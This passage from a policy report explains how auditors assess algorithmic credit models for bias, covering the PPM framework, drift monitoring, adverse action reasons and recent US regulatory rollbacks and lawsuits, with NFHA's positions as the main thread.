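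The process stage covers how the bank builds the model. The auditor starts with the staff, who should be diverse and trained in subjects such as fair lending and privacy, and then turns to two reports on the data. An imbalance report shows how each variable is distributed across protected groups and across borrowers who did and didn't repay. A missingness report shows which values are missing and for whom. If, for example, rent history is missing for 8% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and the bank fills the gaps with an average, it will be guessing about Black applicants nearly four times as often.

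Next, the auditor reviews the bank's tests for proxies and its evidence that it chose the least discriminatory model that meets its goals. The auditor compares the model's accuracy and fairness on its training data with those on separate test data, and checks that individual predictions can be explained. The bank must also document the model's limits. If the model was trained only on loans for family homes, for example, staff shouldn't use it for investment properties.

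In their framework, Akinwumi and colleagues suggest focusing checks of explanations on the tenth of applicants with the highest predictions and the tenth with the lowest. In a model that approves 60% of applicants, the close calls are in neither group. An auditor should also check explanations for people just above and just below the cutoff, where a small error changes the decision.

After launch, the auditor compares live applications with the training data. One of the suggested measures is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, the bank divides applicants into bands and adds up this quantity for every band:

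(live share − training share) × ln(live share ÷ training share)

If 10% of applicants had no rent history in the training data and 20% have none now, the index for two bands, applicants with and without a rent history, is 0.1 × ln(2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as stable, so a bank that watched only this index could conclude that nothing was wrong even though the share of applicants with missing data had doubled.

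PPM guards against this by having the auditor also test whether patterns of missing data have changed significantly and compare fairness before and after launch. If the newcomers without rent histories are mostly Black, the fairness figures may reveal a problem that the overall index does not show. The bank can then retrain, patch or retire the model.

Monitoring also includes security. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which could reveal something about that person's credit. The auditor checks the bank's defences against this, such as differential privacy.

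### What PPM adds to ordinary validation

An ordinary validator mostly checks whether a model does what the bank wants. An auditor using PPM also asks whether the bank's goal is appropriate and who is harmed when the model is wrong. Akinwumi and colleagues contrast this with traditional fair lending analysis, which they say has often focused narrowly on individual inputs and statistical outputs.

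The 2024 comments also treat model risk differently from the 2021 letter. They keep a definition they describe as consistent with the 2011 guidance and add a separate concept, "consumer risk", for potential harm to customers. This is arguably better, because a bank can track both risks without waiting for regulators to redefine anything, and can still do so now that the 2011 guidance is gone.

The main gap in PPM is that it has auditors compare fairness measures without specifying how large a disparity is acceptable, so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The PPM paper calls it the "gold standard" for auditing algorithms but doesn't test it on a real one. PPM is a good checklist, and a bank that worked through it would probably catch problems that ordinary validation misses, but it would be hard to use as a legal standard without adding thresholds.

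### Explaining a refusal

An audit helps regulators and the bank, but a rejected applicant usually sees only the adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, the notice must give the main reasons for the decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Accurate reasons let applicants spot mistakes, work out what to improve and question reasons that look like a cover for discrimination.

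The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to find the reasons when a lender uses a credit score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These can give different answers. In this invented example, an applicant needs 150 points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
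|---|---|---|---|
| Level of debt | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Savings | 35 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 105 | 150 | 170 |

The applicant loses the most points for debt (20) when compared with people who barely passed, but for a short credit history (30) when compared with all applicants. Debt is the more useful answer because people with histories almost as short were approved, and because an applicant can pay off debt but can only wait for a credit history to get longer. In 2021, the coalition similarly warned that the comparison with all applicants might not reliably find the main reasons for a denial.

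Complex models make it harder to explain a refusal because they often don't assign a fixed number of points to each factor. A model might approve people with large debts if they have plenty of savings, and people with low savings if they have few debts, but reject anyone with both large debts and low savings. Neither factor alone explains the refusal, and improving either one would reverse it. Lenders can use software to estimate how much each factor contributed, but the estimate depends on the method and on whom they compare the applicant with.

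The coalition distinguished between explaining individual decisions, which a lender needs to do to write its notices, and understanding how the model works across the whole population, which it needs to do to check for discrimination. The coalition thought that lenders shouldn't use a model unless they could reasonably assess its fair lending risks at both levels. This would rule out some accurate models, and possibly some that are fairer than the simple ones they would replace. The coalition didn't say how to weigh the loss of these models.

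The coalition also criticized a July 2020 CFPB blog post that stressed the rules' "flexibility" and noted that lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It wanted the bureau to confirm that a model's complexity doesn't excuse inaccurate reasons, and to update the commentary on the rules to address machine learning.

The CFPB did the first of these in a May 2022 circular, which states how it interprets the law. It said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders can't tick a reason on its sample form unless that reason is accurate. Neither document changed the two methods in the commentary, so the bureau left the more technical half of the coalition's request unanswered.

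The CFPB's interpretation already supported Rice's position in July 2024, but she asked Congress to go further. She wanted a law requiring explanations in language the public can understand, and notices that give people "a path to improve their outcomes". The coalition had raised this second idea in 2021, but only in a footnote. Such notices would help applicants more than a bare list of reasons, but they would be hard to write. The lender would have to know which changes would actually lead to approval, and the applicant may be unable to change some of the factors that matter most.

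The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025. *NFHA Comment on HFSC Democrats RFI on AI Risks and Modernization* (2026), an August 2026 letter to Representative Waters, criticizes the bureau for withdrawing "a number of important guidance documents" but doesn't name this one. The withdrawal probably affects enforcement more than lenders' duties. A circular can't create or remove a legal obligation, and Regulation B still requires accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. But applicants can rarely tell whether the reasons they receive are accurate, so they depend on examiners to check, and the examiners' agency has withdrawn its clearest statement on the subject.

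## Gaps in oversight and how government responded

A bank, an online lender and a landlord can buy screening software from the same vendor but be regulated quite differently. Examiners regularly check that the bank obeys the fair lending laws. The online lender must obey the same laws but may rarely be examined. The landlord isn't offering credit, so ECOA's requirement to explain a refusal doesn't apply. NFHA criticizes all of these situations in its documents, and they need different remedies.

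### Guidance, supervision and coverage

Lenders lacked instructions even where the law clearly applied. The coalition's 2021 request for guidance on testing was still unmet in July 2024, when Rice also asked for legislation. In March 2025 the National Fair Housing Alliance told the White House that guidance on LDAs should specify which techniques for reducing bias are appropriate, how thoroughly to search for alternatives, what makes an alternative viable, and which fairness measures suit which context. These are the right questions, but NFHA still left it to the government to answer them.

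Even a clear rule does little good if nobody checks whether nonbank lenders and model vendors follow it. The guidance on third-party models that the Brookings agenda proposed in 2021 would have influenced vendors mainly through their customers. However, Jensen and Laxton report that, according to people who answered Treasury, smaller firms may lack the bargaining power to hold vendors to their standards, and vendors may withhold the information needed to assess a model. The law on LDA searches that Rice proposed in 2024 would reach further because a statute, unlike bank guidance, can bind companies that bank examiners don't visit.

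Other decisions fall outside credit law. For example, a bank's software might wrongly flag a customer's payments as suspicious, leading the bank to close the account. The fair lending laws may not cover bank accounts, and the customer may never learn why the account was closed, although the Fair Credit Reporting Act sometimes requires a notice. One respondent told Treasury that imprecise AI models had led to more improper closures, and that banks had no process for appeals.

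The 2021 letter was mainly about lending. In 2024 Rice asked for rights over personal data and protection for people who opt out of automated screening, both of which could also apply outside credit. In August 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance asked directly for requirements like ECOA's to cover other AI decisions in finance and housing, so that people would get specific, accurate reasons they could act on. It also suggested that companies publish a list of the variables their systems use, or keep one for regulators to inspect. The list would cost companies little to produce, and if it included the applicant's college, a regulator would know to investigate that variable. However, it wouldn't show how much weight the model gave to each variable.

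### What others told Treasury

The CFPB told Treasury that existing law covers AI used in fraud screening and similar tools, as well as in lending and credit scoring. On this view, the government mostly needs to enforce the laws it has. NFHA agreed that the laws applied to AI but wanted regulators to explain how to comply with them.

Americans for Financial Reform led a letter from 25 groups, not including NFHA, that put people's rights before managing risk. NFHA has been more willing to use the language of risk, and in its March 2025 letter it recommended a "risk-based approach", with particular attention to uses such as credit scoring and tenant screening. A risk-based system lets companies do less where harm seems unlikely, which saves money but requires someone to judge the likelihood correctly. Rights that apply everywhere avoid that judgement but create some pointless compliance work.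 The two positions are closer than they sound, because NFHA also wanted the government to require impact assessments "categorically".

Some respondents who opposed new rules thought that existing privacy law was sufficient, and that stricter rules could hold back model development, especially if a company had to remove someone's data from a model it had already trained. Others feared that forcing vendors to disclose more would expose trade secrets or help hackers. One warned that a licensing scheme for AI systems could leave the market to a few large providers.

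These objections have some force against broad public disclosure but less against letting a regulator inspect a model in confidence, which would be enough for most of what NFHA wants.

Industry and advocates could agree more easily about nonbanks. Respondents complained that companies offering the same services faced different standards, and many wanted consistent federal rules. Banks have a commercial reason to want their online competitors supervised the same way, and NFHA wants this because applicants need the same protection wherever they apply.

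### Treasury's report of December 2024

In its report on the 103 letters, Treasury kept the balanced view of bias from its original notice. It said models could repeat past redlining (the denial of loans to minority neighbourhoods) or make lenders less reliant on credit scores. Some respondents supported searches for less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs) but wanted regulators to define a less discriminatory model and specify which metrics to use. Others said that bias-reduction methods can be expensive and may bring little improvement.

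Respondents disagreed more about data. Some wanted companies to get customers' permission before sharing their information, instead of sharing it unless customers object. Others replied that consent means little when people have no comparable alternative, and suggested limiting how much data companies collect.

Treasury's five next steps were:

1. Governments, regulators and the industry should keep working together on consistent standards, at home and abroad.
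2. Agencies should study gaps in regulation and the risk of harm to consumers.
3. Financial regulators should coordinate on improving risk management frameworks and clarify what they expect.
4. Agencies and companies should share more information about AI in finance.
5. Financial companies should check that their uses of AI are legal before deployment, and periodically afterwards.

Most of what matters to NFHA comes under the second step:

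| What NFHA had asked for | What Treasury recommended |
|---|---|
| Guidance on testing models and finding LDAs (2021 and 2024) | Regulators could clarify how to assess models for discriminatory effects, including possible LDAs |
| Guidance on third-party models (2021) | Congress should give agencies adequate powers to examine vendors and enforce the law against them |
| Consumer control over personal data (2024) | Agencies should explore whether current laws let people understand, control and correct the use of their data |
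| A legal duty to search for LDAs and replace discriminatory systems (2024) | Nothing equivalent |
| Refusal notices that show applicants how to improve (2024) | Nothing equivalent |

Treasury also suggested that agencies look at how uneven supervision of banks and nonbanks affects the use of AI, and consider how to hold both to consistent standards. Treasury went further than the Brookings agenda on vendors by repeating an earlier call from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior US regulators, for new legislation.

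None of this shows that NFHA influenced Treasury. Jensen and Laxton rarely name respondents, and consumer groups and fintech companies were making similar requests about LDAs in 2024. The recommendations were also weak. Treasury mostly told other agencies to explore, consider or clarify things, and the administration that wrote the report left office the following month.

In autumn 2025, under the next administration, the White House science office invited comments on regulations that hold back AI, including what it called "regulatory mismatches". NFHA (2025) replied in October that civil rights law was not a mismatch but "the legal infrastructure that makes responsible AI possible". It argued that weakening protections would harm consumers and concentrate market power without speeding up AI.

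### The CFPB's new lending rule

The CFPB made three changes to Regulation B on 22 April 2026. It removed the "effects test", the rule's version of disparate impact. It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. And it restricted for-profit companies' special purpose credit programmes, which are designed for groups that have had trouble getting loans.

The bureau justifies the first change by arguing that ECOA forbids intentional discrimination but doesn't authorise claims based on effects alone. This is consistent with what it told Treasury in 2024, because ECOA still applies to AI. But the protection ECOA gives depends on how it is interpreted, and under the bureau's new reading it forbids much less, since few lenders build a model intending to discriminate.

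The change matters most outside mortgages, because mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards, car loans and most business loans, ECOA is the main federal protection, so federal regulators would be much less likely to act against a lender whose model had an unjustified disparity.

The narrower ban on discouragement also affects AI, because algorithms help decide who sees an advertisement. If a lender's system advertises its loans mainly to white neighbourhoods, few people elsewhere will apply, and a test of approval rates won't detect the problem. NFHA's *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB and Acting Director Vought* (2026) warns that regulators will be able to ignore this kind of "digital redlining".

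NFHA sued on 27 May in the federal district court in Washington, together with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS and Relman Colfax, one of the law firms representing the plaintiffs, had both helped write the 2021 letter. A partner at BLDS founded SolasAI, and both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

The plaintiffs argue that Congress meant ECOA to cover disparate impact, and that regulators and courts have applied it that way for decades. They also object that the bureau allowed only thirty days for comments, over Thanksgiving, didn't convene a small business review panel, and made no material change in response to the comments. NFHA's lab estimated that 96% of the unique comments opposed removing disparate impact. An agency has to address commenters' significant arguments, but it doesn't have to follow the majority.

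The plaintiffs could well lose on the main question. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, points out that ECOA lacks the language that usually supports disparate impact claims, and suggests the Supreme Court may well reject them. When the court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on a phrase about making housing unavailable, which ECOA doesn't contain. But judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, and they can give weight to a reading that an agency adopted early and held consistently, which describes the old effects test much better than the new rule.

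A win on procedure would be less valuable, because the bureau could start again and issue a similar rule more carefully.

The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and it took effect on 21 July. Their main motion was due on 29 September and the government's on 10 November, with the last brief due on 12 January 2027. An appeal is likely whoever wins. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that a second lawsuit began on 29 October. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers are challenging the same three changes in a Massachusetts federal court. If the two courts disagree, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the question.

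### Housing regulators and the Federal Trade Commission

HUD makes a more modest case for removing its own disparate impact regulations. According to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, a summary by an association of state housing agencies, the department thinks courts, not a federal agency, should interpret disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Given the 2015 decision, HUD can't easily deny that such liability exists. The regulations date from 2013 and set out what each side has to prove. Without them, courts would still hear these cases but might apply different tests, and a lender operating in several states would find it harder to know whether its model was lawful.

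NFHA opposed HUD's January proposal in February 2026, arguing that it would make algorithmic bias harder to address. In April, HUD also withdrew its guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to digital advertising, the subject of NFHA's case against Facebook. In a further proposal in August, HUD still described the January rule as a proposal.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) also cut back, rescinding orders and bulletins on fair lending and, in February 2026, repealing a regulation on the subject. According to NFHA, these had together required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to report regularly on fair lending and company officers to certify compliance. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FHFA tell both companies in writing how to comply and how it would supervise them. The FHFA neither agreed nor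 disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in August 2026.

On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would stop pursuing disparate impact claims under ECOA. The FTC enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, so the decision widened the gap in supervision that Treasury had suggested narrowing.

### The effort to override state AI laws

State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw, but the administration has tried to limit state law too. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that fifty different sets of AI rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, and that state laws against algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that builds on the second argument. The agency argues that a company may deceive consumers if it makes an accurate model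 less accurate to satisfy a state anti-bias law, and that the federal ban on deception then overrides the state law.

The complaint about fifty sets of rules is reasonable. Many respondents to Treasury shared it, and even NFHA's *Civil Rights Standards Are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (2026) describes a "fractured policy landscape". But most of those respondents wanted consistent federal standards. Congress hasn't passed a general AI law, so overriding state rules now would leave some decisions with no AI-specific rules.

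The argument about accuracy is weaker, at least for lending. A lender that chooses the fairer of two equally accurate models hasn't suppressed anything, and a credit model's output is an estimate of risk, not a statement of fact to the applicant. The FTC would have a better case against a law that required a much less accurate model while letting the company advertise it as the most accurate.

NFHA told the FTC that the agency had relied on flawed data, that consumers expect and support protection against bias, and that the legal case for overriding state law was deficient. It also said that state fair lending laws had existed alongside the FTC's ban on deception for decades. This history is a problem for the FTC's argument because those laws have long limited which facts lenders may use, including some that might have improved their predictions.

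Some states intend to continue enforcement. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in lending and housing. Most states are not among them, so a borrower's protection will increasingly depend on where they live.

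### What NFHA asked of Congress in August 2026

By the time NFHA wrote to Representative Waters, it was planning for the possibility that federal agencies might not enforce the law. Waters had asked how Congress could ensure adequate oversight of vendors when agencies do less. NFHA answered that no single regulator should have exclusive authority over AI in housing and finance, because nobody else could step in if that regulator stopped acting or came to serve the industry. It cited a 2026 study by Emily Black and colleagues to argue that federal supervision had supported much of lenders' effective compliance work.

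Several enforcers with overlapping authority would make oversight harder to shut down, but they would also bring back the inconsistency that companies complained about to Treasury. NFHA didn't say how to resolve conflicts between enforcers, though a federal minimum standard that states could exceed would help.

NFHA wanted civil rights and consumer protection laws to apply to developers, vendors, the companies that deploy a system and its users, with responsibilities that depend on their roles. It saw no basis for giving vendors immunity. It also asked for accessible records of each system's training data, development and monitoring. These would help a court decide whether a discriminatory result came from the vendor's model or from the cutoff the lender chose. Waters had also asked which laws Congress should amend and whether companies should ever get a safe harbour, meaning protection from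 liability if they follow set steps. NFHA named the existing laws that apply but proposed no specific amendment. It also didn't say whether a lender that tests its models properly should get any protection, which matters because lenders have said they fear that testing could create evidence against them.

NFHA used the 2008 financial crisis to argue for state powers. Before the crisis, some federal banking agencies blocked states from overseeing banks' lending, with what NFHA calls "disastrous results". In 2009 the Supreme Court let states enforce their own fair lending laws against national banks, and in 2010 Congress limited the agencies' power to override state law. The comparison is a fair warning against removing one set of supervisors while another is inactive, though the crisis had many other causes.

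Finally, NFHA asked Congress to protect private enforcement. Fair housing organisations can detect patterns in a model's decisions by collecting complaints and testing systems, which a single rejected applicant can hardly do. Many of these organisations depend on a federal grant programme that NFHA says the administration keeps trying to defund. NFHA is asking for money for its own members, but the request follows from the rest of its argument, because a right to sue over a model is little use to someone who can't afford to find out what the model does.
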